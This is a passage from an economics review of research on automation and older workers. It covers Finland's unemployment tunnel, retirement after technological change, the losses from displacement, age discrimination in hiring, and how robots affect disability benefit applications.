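Casas and Román (2023), in *Early retired or automatized?*, used a survey of older people in 26 European countries to study retirement directly. They conclude that automation plays a significant part in decisions to retire early, and that its effect differs by sex, education and type of employment. They point out that governments are raising the pension age while technology is pushing some workers out before they reach it. But they measured automation partly with Frey and Osborne's risk scores, so their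 results concern people whose jobs seem easy to automate, whether or not an employer had brought in a machine.

### Finland's unemployment tunnel

The clearest evidence that benefits affect the outcome comes from Finland, where older people could go from a job to unemployment benefits and then straight to a pension. Yashiro, Kyyrä and colleagues, in *Technology, labour market institutions and early retirement*, describe the rules as they stood around 2020:

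- Most unemployed people could draw benefits for up to 400 weekdays, or about 18 months.
- People aged 58 or over who had worked for at least five of the past 20 years could draw them for 500 weekdays, or about 23 months.
- Those who were at least 61 when the 500 days ran out could keep drawing benefits until they took their old-age pension, or until 65 at the latest. They could take the pension from the age of 63 years and nine months.

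Someone who lost a job at 59 would be 61 when the ordinary benefits ran out, and would still have an income until retirement. The authorities also applied the job-search requirements leniently. Finns call this route the "unemployment tunnel".

The government raised the age of entry to the tunnel from 57 in 2007 to 2011, to 58 in 2012 to 2014 and 59 in 2015 to 2017. This allowed Yashiro and colleagues to compare people of the same age with and without access. For example, a 57-year-old could enter the tunnel in 2011 but not in 2012. Employees of other ages, whose access did not change, show how much the general state of the economy affected exits.

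The data cover private-sector employees aged 50 to 64 between 2007 and 2017, all of whom had been with the same employer for two years. They contain about 3.1 million yearly observations. After allowing for age, sex, education, marital status, region and year, the extra chance of leaving work in a given year, in percentage points, was

0.89 × T + 1.76 × U + 1.34 × T × U

T is how many standard deviations the automation risk of the person's occupation is above average. U is 1 if the person can enter the tunnel and 0 otherwise. The last term is the important one because it allows the tunnel to have a larger effect on people in exposed jobs.

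The average yearly chance of leaving at 57 or 58 was 5.1 percent for people without access. If we use this figure for someone with average automation risk, the formula gives the following chances.

| Automation risk of the job | Without access to the tunnel | With access |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| Average | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| One standard deviation above average | 6.0% | 9.1% |

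Access to the tunnel adds 3.1 points for the most exposed of these three workers and only 0.4 points for the least exposed. Yashiro and colleagues report a combined increase of about 80 percent, or 4 points, from the average worker without access to the most exposed worker with it. Exposure alone would account for 0.9 of those points.

The estimated effect on people in safe jobs is very small partly because the formula makes the tunnel's effect change in a straight line with automation risk. But the results by education fit the same pattern. Access to the tunnel raised the yearly chance of leaving by about 1.7 percentage points among people with basic or secondary education and by 0.7 points among graduates. Among graduates, the tunnel's effect did not clearly vary with how exposed their jobs were.

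Benefits mattered even more when the researchers measured exposure by how routine a job was. Without access to the tunnel, people in more routine jobs were no more likely to leave work than others with similar characteristics. With access, a one standard deviation increase in how routine the job was raised the chance of leaving in a given year by 1.8 percentage points. Most of the additional leavers became unemployed, but some went onto disability benefits. This surprised Yashiro and colleagues, because people usually use the tunnel and disability benefits as substitutes.

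The changes in the entry age are good evidence that the tunnel made people leave work. There is weaker evidence that exposed workers responded more because of technology. About a third of the people in high-risk jobs had only a basic education, compared with a tenth in low-risk jobs. Someone in a tiring or badly paid job may be glad to stop at 58 even if nobody plans to automate it, and the study does not control for pay, health or physical demands. It also measures how exposed occupations are to automation, not what technology employers bought.

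It is also unclear whether workers or employers made the decision. An employer that wants to cut staff may prefer to lay off people who will have an income until they retire. The tunnel could then increase layoffs among older workers who wanted to stay, and calling their departure early retirement would make it sound more voluntary than it was.

Yashiro and colleagues used their estimates to simulate the chance that someone employed at 50 would still have a job at 63 under three versions of the rules. With entry to the tunnel from 57, the chance was 16 percentage points lower for people with above-average automation risk than for those with below-average risk. Raising the entry age to 59 reduced the gap to 15 points, and abolishing the extended benefit reduced it to 10. The gap narrowed almost entirely because high-risk workers stayed in work longer.

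The simulation assumes that the tunnel has the same effect up to age 64, although the reforms in the data changed access only at 57 and 58. The direction of its result fits the effect of an earlier reform in 2005, which raised the entry age from 55 to 57. Research that the Finnish team cites found that this reform added seven months of employment per private-sector worker between ages 54 and 63. In December 2020 the Finnish government announced that it would phase out the extended benefit by 2025.

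### Why the route out of work differs

The comparison of German counties covers the effects of robots and import competition under the same benefit rules. Older manufacturing workers in counties with high robot exposure mostly left their jobs without first becoming unemployed. More of them drew unemployment benefits first, often with a severance payment from the employer, where competition from Chinese and Eastern European imports was strong. Bertermann and colleagues suggest that robots left total employment stable, so employers could not easily justify layoffs. Import competition caused job losses, which gave older workers a clearer claim to unemployment benefits.

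A study that tracks only one route out of work can miss most of automation's effect on older workers. In Germany, early retirements followed the introduction of robots, and they would not have shown up in unemployment records. In Finland, people in exposed jobs left mainly through unemployment benefits, so a study using only pension records would have missed most of the exits.

Many of these estimates also come from years when retiring early was easier. For much of the period the German study covers, some unemployed people could retire at 60 without the full deduction from their pension. The government later raised that age to 63 and then ended this option for people born after 1952. A German worker who loses a job to automation at 60 today has less reason to retire at once, so the earlier figures may overstate how many would do so. Netspar's *Technological Change and Retirement Intentions*,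 a research project covering 20 countries, is meant to establish under which institutions robots, ICT and artificial intelligence lead people to plan on retiring earlier or later.

In the expected-loss formula, a benefit that lasts until pension age raises S, the extra chance of leaving, but lowers C, the worker's own cost of leaving, because taxpayers cover part of it. Abolishing the benefit keeps more people in work, but those who still lose their jobs must find another one or live on less, as many of the older Chinese workers had to.

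## Why do some older workers leave instead of learning a new technology?

Many of the older workers who left exposed jobs could have stayed if they had learned to use the new technology. Whether learning pays depends partly on how long a person expects to keep working. If learning costs c today and adds g a year to pay for the remaining n years of a career, it is worthwhile at interest rate r when

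g × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r > c

The left-hand side is the present value of the gains, which is less than their sum because money received later is worth less than money received now. For example, at an interest rate of 3 percent, a worker might consider a course that costs $8,000, including lost working time, and adds $2,000 a year to pay.

| Years of work left | Present value of the gains | Gain or loss after the cost |
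|---|---|---|
| 3 | $5,700 | −$2,300 |
| 4 | $7,400 | −$600 |
| 5 | $9,200 | +$1,200 |
| 20 | $29,800 | +$21,800 |

The course breaks even after about 4.3 years. A 62-year-old who plans to retire at 65 would lose money on it, while a 45-year-old would gain, even if both learn equally fast. If the older worker learns more slowly and the cost rises to $12,000, breaking even takes 6.7 years.

An older worker may learn a technology that transforms the job but ignore a minor upgrade, because a larger gain can cover the cost of training in fewer years. If the new skill adds $3,000 a year instead of $2,000, three years of gains are worth about $8,500, and the 62-year-old should take the course. If the technology will be obsolete in five years, a 30-year-old gets only five years of gains from it, the same as a 60-year-old who retires at 65.

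The decision to learn can also affect when a worker retires. A 60-year-old who intends to stop at 63 has no reason to take the course. But if the new skill would make the job attractive enough to keep until 66, six years of gains would be worth about $10,800, enough to justify the course. A plan to retire soon and a refusal to learn can each cause the other, so it is hard to tell from data which came first.

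### Steady change and sudden change

The economists Bartel and Sicherman argued that steady and unexpected technological change should affect retirement differently. Industries that change steadily train workers throughout their careers, and recent training gives people a reason to stay and benefit from it. But steady change also makes skills obsolete sooner, which reduces that benefit, so the overall effect is unclear from theory alone. An unexpected change gives people near retirement a lot to learn and little time to benefit from it.

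Bartel and Sicherman (1990), in *Technological Change and the Careers of Older Workers*, studied how technological change affects retirement by matching data on technological change and required training in 35 industrial sectors to a survey of older American men. *Technological Change and the Labor Market* (Bartel and Sicherman, 1999) summarises the results for 1966 to 1983. Men in industries with faster average change retired later than other men. When change in an industry sped up unexpectedly, men retired earlier, especially those aged 65 and over.

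The finding that men retired early after unexpected change is more convincing than the finding that they retired late in industries that change quickly. People who like learning may choose fast-changing industries, and they might have retired late in any industry. Bartel and Sicherman's later research on young workers makes this plausible. It found that such industries pay more mainly because abler people work in them. People can't choose an industry because of a change they don't expect, so this sorting is less likely to explain the early retirements. Both results use productivity growth across a whole industry as a stand-in for new technology, since the survey did not record what had changed in each man's job.

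### The erosion effect and the wage effect

*Technical Progress and Early Retirement* (Ahituv and Zeira, 2004) models an older worker whose industry adopts a better technology. The worker can learn it, keep using the old one or retire. Young people enter the industry with the new technology and produce more, which lowers the price of the product. If the new technology is b times as productive as the old one, someone who keeps using the old one earns 1/b of the going wage.

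Learning a new technology is better than carrying on as before if it takes no more than L × (1 − 1/b) years, where L is the number of years left in the worker's career and b is the new technology's productivity relative to the old one's. If the technology is 25 percent more productive, the limit is a fifth of the remaining career, which is four years for a worker with 20 years left and about seven months for one with three. Those who don't learn it take a 20 percent pay cut, and some of them prefer to retire. Ahituv and Zeira call this loss of usable skill the erosion effect.

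Technological progress can also give older workers a reason to postpone retirement. When technology improves across many industries at once, wages rise throughout the economy, so an older worker in an industry where nothing has changed can earn more without learning anything new. Older workers do not receive the whole benefit, however. *Technological Progress and the Earnings of Older Workers* (Gorodnichenko, Laitner and colleagues, 2013) estimates that young workers' earnings grow in line with productivity, while those of a 60-year-old man grow only 85 to 90 percent as fast. If productivity rises by 2 percent a year, the older man's pay rises by 1.7 or 1.8 percent.

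To isolate the erosion effect, Ahituv and Zeira subtracted average productivity growth across all industries from growth in each man's own industry. The difference should reflect changes that affect his skills but not wages in general. They followed 5,217 American men aged 50 to 64 through interviews in 1992, 1994 and 1996, and looked at those who had been in the labour force two years before each interview. An extra percentage point of yearly productivity growth in a man's industry raised his chance of being out of work by 1.58 percentage points. The effect was about half as large when they allowed for wealth, pensions and union membership.

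The effect was stronger among production workers, and there was no clear effect among managers, clerks and other non-production workers. This fits the erosion account, because a machine operator's skills are more specific to one industry's technology than a manager's. Ahituv and Zeira also considered whether the causation ran the other way, with industries becoming more productive because they had dismissed their least productive older workers. If so, the remaining older workers should have been better paid in fast-growing industries, but they were not.

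These results seem to contradict Bartel and Sicherman's finding that men retire later in industries that change faster. *Technical Progress and Early Retirement* (2008), a summary of later work on the same model, argues that the earlier test mixed the erosion effect with the wage effect. The time span may also matter, because Ahituv and Zeira measured growth over the previous five years. Their figure therefore combines lasting differences between industries with recent surprises, which Bartel and Sicherman separated.

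Across the whole economy, erosion seems to have had the stronger effect. Using American data from after the Second World War, Ahituv and Zeira found that faster technical progress reduced the share of men over 55 who were in the labour force. That estimate is less certain than the comparison of industries because it depends on a statistical method for separating lasting technical progress from temporary booms.

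### What happened when computers reached the office

Office computers were an unexpected change for a generation of workers. Almost every American who had retired by 2017 had left high school before computers mattered much in the job market, and many of the men had to learn to type before they could use one.

Friedberg (1999), in *The Impact of Technological Change on Older Workers*, found that older Americans who didn't use a computer on the job were 25 percent more likely to leave work between 1992 and 1996 than those who did. Using a computer may have kept people in work, but people who already planned to work longer also had more reason to learn how to use one.

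Friedberg tried to separate the two explanations by using the average computer use of younger workers in the same type of job as an instrument. A 58-year-old's retirement plans cannot affect whether 35-year-olds in similar jobs use computers. An early version of the paper estimated that computer use reduced the chance of retiring by 30 percent, but the estimates in the 1999 version were inconclusive and pointed to an effect mainly at ages 55 to 59. The published version, Friedberg (2003), concludes that the causation probably ran in both directions. The instrument is imperfect because jobs in which young people use computers also tend to be desk jobs, which are easier to keep at 60. Friedberg controlled for many job characteristics, but the link between computer use and later retirement is still better established than its cause.

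Hudomiet and Willis (2021), in *Computerization, Obsolescence, and the Length of Working Life*, compared age groups rather than computer users with non-users. They measured how far computer use among workers aged 50 to 69 fell short of use among those aged 40 to 49 with the same occupation, education, sex and race. If 70 percent of secretaries in their forties used word processors and only 60 percent of older ones did, the "knowledge gap" was 10 percentage points. They calculated these gaps from American surveys between 1984 and 2017, and linked them to more than seven million records of workers who were interviewed twice, a year apart.

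One version of the analysis tests whether older people in an occupation left work more often in years when the gap was unusually large. A stricter version compares older workers with people in their forties in the same occupation and year, which removes the effect of anything that affects both age groups equally, such as a general fall in demand for typists.

A gap of 10 points raised the share of older workers who left the labour force each year by 1 to 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 8 percent. It also led more people to switch from full-time to part-time jobs. Annual pay fell by 6 to 7 percent, partly because people worked fewer weeks. Among those who worked all year, pay fell by about 2.5 percent in the stricter comparison. The effects on exits and pay were larger for women, office workers and people with some college education. Exits rose most among people aged 60 to 64.

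The effect on people who lacked computer skills was probably much larger than these averages. With a gap of 10 points, only about one older worker in ten lacks a skill their job requires. If those workers account for all the extra exits, their chance of leaving rose by 10 to 14 points a year, more than doubling. Friedberg found a smaller difference, 25 percent, partly because her non-users included people such as roofers, who were under no pressure to use a computer.

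The two studies are therefore compatible, since a computer could lengthen the career of a bookkeeper who learned to use it and shorten the career of one who did not. Hudomiet and Willis give better evidence that the technology itself caused exits, because one person's retirement plans have almost no effect on the average for an occupation. But computers also reduced the number of secretaries that offices needed, as managers began to type their own letters. If firms cut staff by offering early retirement to the oldest, exits would rise with the knowledge gap even among secretaries who could use a word processor. Controlling for the size of each occupation did not change the results, but that control does not account for which workers the firms chose to cut.

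The knowledge gap peaked in the late 1980s and early 1990s among skilled workers and later in less skilled jobs. It had largely disappeared by the mid-2010s, which may be partly because some workers left instead of learning. If six of ten older clerks use a computer and two of the other four retire, the share of users rises from 60 to 75 percent without anyone learning to use one.

The gap closed, so the long-run figures from Belbase and Chen show little harm to older workers in particular. Comparing the jobs employed people held in 1979 and 2017 can easily miss a rise in exits concentrated in the 1980s and 1990s.

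### Ability, time or the employer

Older workers may fail to learn a technology because they find it harder, because they have too few working years left to benefit or because their employer won't train them. Friedberg found that computer use was nearly the same at most ages and dropped only among the oldest workers. If declining fluid abilities were the main obstacle, it should have fallen steadily from early adulthood. Friedberg concluded that the oldest workers used computers less because they were about to retire. Hudomiet and Willis also found that older workers eventually used computers at work as much as younger people in the same occupation, but this is weaker evidence about ability because the older workers of 2015 had encountered computers at a younger age than those of 1985.

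Having few years left before retirement is also only part of the explanation. In the Chinese data, exposure to robots led people under 45 to train more but had no clear effect on those aged 45 to 59. In the example at the start of this section, someone ten years from retirement would gain about $17,000 from an $8,000 course. Many of the older Chinese workers had that long left, so cost, access to courses or doubts about finding a job afterwards must also have mattered.

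Employers make a similar calculation, but over the time they expect the worker to stay with the firm. A 30-year-old may leave for a competitor after five years, just as a 60-year-old may retire after five. If both cost the same to train and would bring the firm the same gain each year, it has no financial reason to prefer the younger one. A firm that still trains only the 30-year-old is probably acting on a belief about age. The National Academies' *Understanding the Aging Workforce* (2022) treats age discrimination and stereotyping as influences on the demand for older workers that are separate from automation.

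How people left work is only limited evidence of who made the decision. Ahituv and Zeira found that faster technical progress mainly led older men into unemployment, which suggests that employers dismissed them. Hudomiet and Willis found no clear rise in unemployment, which looks more like workers choosing to retire. But they observed people only twice, a year apart, so someone who lost a job, searched for six months and gave up would appear to have gone straight into retirement. The two studies also describe different workers, since the effect Ahituv and Zeira found was strongest among production workers and the one Hudomiet and Willis found was strongest among office staff.

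Training seems to do little to keep older workers in work, so a lack of it is probably not the main reason they leave. *Extended Working Lives in Denmark and Finland* (Komp-Leukkunen, 2024) cites research by Behaghel and colleagues showing that training helped older workers stay in work in the late 1990s, but not enough to offset the effect of computers in pushing them out. Komp-Leukkunen's own study covers about 2,400 Danes and Finns aged 51 to 70 in 2017. Those who had used a computer at work were more likely to still be working, but among these computer users, having received computer training made no difference.

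By then nearly everyone in both countries used computers, so a basic course may no longer have added much. The study also could not control for education or occupation, and employers may have sent the people who struggled most on courses, which would hide a benefit. Selection can also make computer skills look more valuable than they are. Komp-Leukkunen cites German research by Schleife in which the link between computer use and staying in work disappeared after controls for the characteristics of workers and their firms.

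## How much does an older worker lose when a job disappears?

Older Americans have been slightly less likely than younger ones to lose a job, but those who do lose one take longer to find another and often never work again. Most evidence on the size of this loss, C in the expected-loss formula, comes from plant closures and bankruptcies. When a whole firm closes, workers lose their jobs however well they perform, so researchers can be fairly sure that the closure caused their later losses.

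### Long service protects workers, but age does not

Since 1984 the US government has regularly asked a large sample of people whether they lost a job because their plant closed or moved, there was too little work, or their position was abolished. Munnell, Sass and colleagues (2006), in *Do older workers face greater risk of displacement?*, found that people aged 50 to 64 had lower displacement rates than those aged 20 to 49 between 1984 and 2004, because they had worked longer for their employers. Among people with the same length of service, the older ones were more likely to lose their jobs.

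Suppose the risk of displacement is 4 percent for younger workers with long service and 12 percent for those with short service, while for older workers it is 5 and 14 percent respectively. If 30 percent of younger workers and 60 percent of older workers have long service, the overall risk is 9.6 percent for younger workers and 8.6 percent for older ones. But an older worker who has to start again with a new employer faces the 14 percent risk.

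Older workers' overall advantage later shrank. In *Why Are Older Workers at Greater Risk of Displacement?*, Munnell, Sass and Zhivan (2009) report that between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s, the three-year displacement rate rose from 7.3 to 8.0 percent at ages 50 to 64, and from 8.1 to 8.3 percent at ages 35 to 49. They conclude that the advantage had disappeared, which slightly overstates the result because a small gap remained. A rough calculation from their margins of error suggests that the narrowing falls just short of statistical significance at the 5 percent level.

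In both periods, having ten or more years with an employer, rather than one to four, lowered an older worker's risk of job loss by almost 9 percentage points. But fewer people had such long service, as median tenure for workers aged 50 to 64 fell from 13 years in 1984 to 10 in 2006. Working in manufacturing added about 3 points to an older worker's risk in the 1990s and 8.5 points in the early 2000s. Munnell and her co-authors attribute this increase to technical change, but the survey does not record whether people lost their jobs to machines or to imports.

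More recent figures suggest that older workers still have some protection. In *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy*, Pizzinelli and Tavares (2025) used monthly American data from 2010 to 2019 and found that men aged 55 to 69 were less likely than younger men to go from a job into unemployment, especially if they had not been to college. That measure includes people who quit but misses anyone who retires immediately after a layoff.

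The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) counts 3.3 million Americans who lost jobs they had held for at least three years between 2023 and 2025, up from 2.6 million in the previous survey. People aged 55 to 64 made up 28 percent of the workers counted in the previous survey, but they also hold many of the country's long-held jobs, so this share does not measure their risk of job loss.

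### Fewer older workers find another job

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024) describes the situation in January 2024 of people who had lost long-held jobs in the previous three years.

| Age | Working | Unemployed | Not looking for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–54 | 74.5% | 16.7% | 8.8% |
| 55–64 | 55.3% | 16.1% | 28.6% |
| 65 and over | 34.4% | 13.1% | 52.5% |

Displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were no more likely to be unemployed than younger ones, but they were three times as likely to have stopped looking for work. Because the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, it leaves out nearly all of the difference between the age groups.

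By January 2026, 73 percent of displaced workers aged 25 to 54 were back at work, compared with 57 percent of those aged 55 to 64 and 39 percent of those 65 and over. In January 2004 the share was 56 percent at ages 55 to 64 and 24 percent at 65 and over, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Reemployment of displaced workers by age, January 2004* (2004). The chances of returning to work have thus hardly improved in two decades for people in their late fifties and early sixties, although more of them now have degrees.

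Some older workers who lose a job would have retired anyway, so measuring the loss requires comparing them with similar people who kept their jobs. Chan and Stevens (2001), in *Job Loss and Employment Behavior of Older Workers*, did this using a survey of Americans over 50. Four years after a job loss at 55, the employment rate was 20 percentage points lower than among similar workers who had not lost a job. Chan and Stevens modelled the chances of finding a new job and of leaving it, because a return to work may not last. For example, if eight in ten displaced workers find a job but a quarter of those soon leave it, only six in ten are working.

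Older workers who keep searching for a job face a moderate delay. In Pizzinelli and Tavares's data, an unemployed male graduate aged 55 to 69 had an 18 percent chance of finding work in a given month, compared with 27 percent for one aged 21 to 34. If the chance stays the same every month, the average search lasts 1 divided by that chance, which is 5.6 months for the older man and 3.7 for the younger. They write that the younger man's search lasts just under three months, which does not match their own calculation. Two extra months without pay cost a sixth of a year's earnings. The calculation leaves out people who stop searching, who account for much more of the loss.

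### The loss in years of pay

Deelen, de Graaf-Zijl and van den Berge (2018), in *Labour market effects of job displacement for prime-age and older workers*, studied Dutch firms that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2009. They matched about 19,000 employees of these firms with 50,000 people of the same age, sex, education, industry, region and length of service who worked elsewhere. They left out anyone over 54 to keep early retirement from affecting the results. The table shows how far the displaced workers fell behind.

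| | Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, first year (percentage points) | −28 | −23 |
| Employment, second year | −18 | −12 |
| Employment, sixth year | −6 | −4 |
| Monthly wage if working, first year | −5.5% | −4.2% |
| Monthly wage if working, third year | −4.5% | −2.8% |
| Monthly wage if working, sixth year | −3.3% | −3.3% |

Over all six years, the employment gaps add up to about 10 months of lost work for the older group and 7.5 months for the younger. Someone in the older group who worked throughout would lose about three months' pay to lower wages. The exact matching excluded most displaced workers because they had no identical counterpart. In 2005, for example, Deelen and colleagues could match only about a sixth of them, and those they matched earned more than the rest.

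Wages seem to matter more in the United States. Johnson and Mommaerts (2011), in *Age Differences in Job Displacement, Job Search, and Reemployment*, found that among displaced men who found new work, the median hourly wage was 20 percent lower than before at ages 50 to 61, but only 2 percent lower at ages 25 to 34. This comparison understates the younger men's loss, because a 28-year-old who kept his job would probably have had several raises in the meantime.

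Bartal, Becard and Bertheau (2024) take those missed raises into account in *Age and the U-Shaped Cost of Job Loss*. They add up earnings over many years, discount later income at 5 percent a year, and express the loss as a share of what the person would otherwise have earned. In data from the United States, Germany and Brazil, people in their thirties lose the smallest share. The second column below shows the losses from their model, which they fitted to the American labour market. The last column converts them into years of pay, assuming constant pay and the time spans used in the American data.

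| Age at job loss | Share of future earnings lost | Years counted | Loss in years of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15% | 20 | 1.9 |
| 35 | 10% | 20 | 1.2 |
| 45 | 17% | 15 | 1.8 |
| 55 | 25% | 10 | 1.9 |

Someone who loses a job at 55 loses about 50% more than someone who loses one at 35, but no more years of pay than someone who loses one at 25. The 25-year-old, however, loses years of a low starting salary and has decades left to make up for it. Young workers lose out because they miss the part of a career in which pay rises fastest, while older workers have skills that were useful only to their old employer and face firms reluctant to hire people close to retirement.

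Age is still a poor guide to what any one person will lose. In *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, Athey, Simon and colleagues (2023) studied Swedish workers whose workplaces closed. Annual earnings fell by 24 percent on average in the short run, and a third of that loss remained after ten years. Older workers lost more at every level of schooling. But when the researchers divided workers into 80 groups by age and schooling, they could identify in nearly every group a quarter who lost more than 30 percent and another quarter who lost less than 15 percent.

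*Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) finds that losses differ widely even among people of the same age, sex and education who lost their jobs at the same firm. Those who lost little had quickly changed industry, occupation or, above all, region. In the Swedish data, hardly anyone moved to another area for work.

Athey and colleagues also looked for the best rule for choosing whom to help based on only two characteristics. The rule they found gave priority to older workers in routine occupations. Exposure and loss may therefore be correlated, and if so, the expected-loss formula understates the harm to older workers.

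The Swedish results also show larger losses among less educated people, but this pattern may not hold everywhere. In American data, *Heterogeneous Effects of Job Displacement on Earnings* (2020) finds the largest effects mostly among older male graduates and others who would have earned a lot if they had kept their jobs.

### When the whole industry is shrinking

Studies of bankruptcies may understate how much workers lose to automation. A bookkeeper whose employer goes bankrupt can look for the same work at another firm, but this is much harder if software has reduced the need for bookkeepers everywhere. The Dutch results support this. In the first year, the employment rate of older workers from industries that were declining in their region was 8.5 percentage points lower than that of older workers from stable or growing industries. For people aged 35 to 44, the difference was only 2 points.

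Older people who found work in a different industry also earned about 4 to 6 percent less than those who stayed in the same one, compared with 2 to 3 percent less for the younger group. Long service makes losing a job less likely, but it also made finding work afterwards harder. Seven or more years with the old employer lowered an older worker's chance of having a job in the first year after the job loss by 9 percentage points, compared with 5 for a younger worker. These comparisons are less reliable than the main Dutch results, because people who have long service or change industry may differ from others in other ways.

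A closure puts everyone out of work at once, while the losses at automating Dutch firms built up gradually. Workers who see automation coming may have time to find another job before they lose their current one.

Pizzinelli and Tavares tracked American men's employment by year of birth as manufacturing declined between 1980 and 2000. For men born between 1935 and 1944, manufacturing's share of employment fell by more than 7 percentage points and the share in better-paid industries fell by about 2, while the share in worse-paid industries rose by about 9. For men born between 1945 and 1954, manufacturing's share fell by only 3 points, with 2 going to worse-paid industries and 1 to better-paid ones. Men born between 1955 and 1964 moved mainly from low-paid industries into high-paid ones.

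Pizzinelli and Tavares conclude that automation harmed the oldest group most and left the youngest mostly unharmed. The oldest men were 36 to 45 in 1980, not in their late forties and early fifties as the paper describes them. The harm, if automation caused it, therefore began in mid-career and lasted until they were old.

But the survivor problem could produce much of the same pattern. If 30 of 100 men work in factories at 40, and half of them but only a quarter of the others have retired by 60, manufacturing's share of those still working falls by 8 points. The youngest men were 16 to 25 in 1980, when many people that age had low-paid first jobs they would have left anyway. The decline of routine office work between 2000 and 2019 also fits the account less well than Pizzinelli and Tavares suggest, because the share of men in such jobs barely fell among those who were 36 to 45 when the decline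 began.

### Do employers react to age or to expected productivity?

Researchers test for age discrimination in hiring by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in signs of age, such as the year the applicant left school. Lahey (2008), in *Age, Women, and Hiring*, did this for women seeking entry-level jobs in Massachusetts and Florida. Younger applicants were over 40 percent more likely to get an interview.

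For *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, Neumark, Burn and Button (2019) sent more than 40,000 job applications from invented people aged about 30, 50 and 65. Employers hiring for administrative jobs responded to 14.4 percent of applications from the youngest women and 7.6 percent of those from the oldest. At those rates, a woman of 30 needs to send about 7 applications for each reply, and a woman of 65 about 13. The evidence of discrimination against older men was much weaker.

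Earlier experiments may have exaggerated the problem by giving 60-year-old applicants the same short work history as 30-year-olds, which could make employers wonder what the older applicants had been doing. Neumark and his co-authors gave some older applicants longer histories, and the gap for women remained.

Economists disagree about why employers are reluctant to hire older workers. Lahey found no evidence that employers simply disliked them, but some signs of statistical discrimination, which means judging applicants by beliefs about their group. Deelen and colleagues note that older workers may cost more relative to what they produce, because pay often rises with seniority. The Congressional Research Service's *Older Displaced Workers* mentions the cost of health insurance as a factor employers may lawfully consider. In the model by Bartal and colleagues, even firms without prejudice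 avoid hiring people near retirement, because the firms have fewer years to recover the cost of filling the job.

As with training, that reason is weak if younger recruits soon leave. Employers may also be wrong to believe that older workers are less productive. At the German truck plant, output did not decline with age up to at least 60. Studies that use fictitious applicants cannot show whether such beliefs are correct, because nobody hires the applicants and sees how well they work.

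Discrimination also cannot explain the whole gap in re-employment. The clearest bias in the experiments is against older women, but Johnson and Mommaerts found a larger age gap among men. Each month, displaced men aged 50 to 61 were 39 percent less likely to find work than those aged 25 to 34, while for women the difference was 18 percent. Older men may have lost better-paid jobs and so had more reason to turn down job offers.

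## Do robots spare workers' health and keep them off disability benefits?

Many people stop working because of bad health rather than job loss. If robots take over the work that wears people out, fewer people should apply for disability benefits in places where robots spread. To test this, Altindag and colleagues used confidential records of applications for Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) from 557 American commuting zones. They compared changes in application rates with the growth in robots between 2004 and 2016, using earlier robot growth in Europe as an instrument.

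One more robot per thousand workers lowered applications for disability benefits by about 8 a year per 100,000 working-age residents. The fall was largest among people aged 55 to 64, at about 13 per 100,000, and the share of that age group in work rose by 0.28 percentage points. The table shows the effect on each group.

| | Aged 18–34 | Aged 35–54 | Aged 55–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications per 100,000 men | −8.9 | −9.0 | −9.4 |
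| Applications per 100,000 women | −3.1 | −3.7 | −16.7 |
| Applications per 100,000, both sexes | −6.0 | −6.1 | −13.4 |
| Share in work (percentage points) | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.28 |

Among people aged 55 to 64, the fall is clear for women but not statistically significant for men. The estimate for older men is close to zero when the researchers leave out the years around the Great Recession, and 13 per 100,000 when they account for robots in neighbouring areas. The gap between older men and older women is within the margin of error, so these results don't show that robots helped women more.

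Older people also apply for disability benefits more often to begin with, which makes the fall in their applications look larger. In percentage terms, one more robot per thousand workers lowered applications by about 0.9 percent at both ages 55 to 64 and ages 18 to 34, although the estimate for the younger group is imprecise. People aged 55 to 64 account for about 30 percent of the total fall, less than those aged 35 to 54, who are more numerous.

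### From 8 applications to $3.4 billion

The average commuting zone gained 2.32 robots per thousand workers between 2004 and 2016. At 8.2 fewer applications per 100,000 residents for each additional robot per thousand workers, that comes to about 19 fewer applications per 100,000 residents. The 557 zones have about 191 million working-age residents, and adding up the effect zone by zone gives about 35,000 fewer applications a year.

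To put a price on these, Altindag and colleagues borrowed figures from research on the extra applications that people filed during the Great Recession. Of those, 41.8 percent led to benefits, and each award cost about $233,500 in SSDI payments and Medicare, the public health insurance that comes with them. The saving is therefore

35,000 × 0.418 × $233,500 ≈ $3.4 billion

for each year's applications, or about $17,000 for each of the roughly 203,000 robots added. This is the present value of benefits that people would have drawn over many years, not cash that the government saves in a single year. Sampling error in the 8.2 alone puts the total anywhere between $1.1 billion and $5.7 billion.

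The saving is smaller if the people who did not apply were close to retirement. Disability benefits turn into retirement benefits at 66, so an award costs about $279,000 at age 50 but only $115,000 at age 60. If all of these people were 60 and 40 percent of them would have received benefits, the saving would be $1.6 billion.

These totals cover only the 557 zones, which accounted for about 72 percent of the country's SSDI applications in 2004 and 62 percent in 2016. They also assume that robots had no effect on places that received none, which the comparison of areas cannot test. If car plants with robots took business from plants elsewhere, some people who lost work at those other plants may have applied for benefits.

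Even if the estimate is correct, the effect is small. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the application rate by about 0.74 percent, so a gain of 2.32 robots per thousand lowered it by about 1.7 percent. SSDI applications fell across the United States after 2010. Manasi Deshpande and colleagues (2026), cited by Altindag and colleagues, attribute the decline in the programme mainly to fewer applications, and credit better job opportunities, particularly for less skilled men. Altindag and colleagues suggest that robots may have created some of these opportunities, but an effect of less than 2 percent can explain only a small part of the national decline.

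### Less strain, more jobs or fewer claims?

Robots could have lowered applications by making work less physically harmful. They could also have raised local employment, so that people with health problems kept a job instead of claiming benefits. Or people with the same health and job prospects may have become less likely, or less able, to apply. SSDI covers only people who have worked recently enough, so someone who lost a factory job years ago may no longer qualify. The study measures only the combined result, so it cannot separate these explanations.

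A rise of 0.28 percentage points in the employment rate means 280 more people in work for every 100,000 aged 55 to 64, compared with 13 fewer disability applications a year. If just one in twenty of those extra workers would otherwise have applied in a given year, higher employment alone would account for the fall in applications.

The size of the employment gain is uncertain. Altindag and colleagues also estimated it for four three-year periods, and those estimates should add up to the estimate for the whole period. They do for all ages combined, but for people aged 55 to 64 they add up to 0.12 points instead of 0.28, a difference too large to come from rounding.

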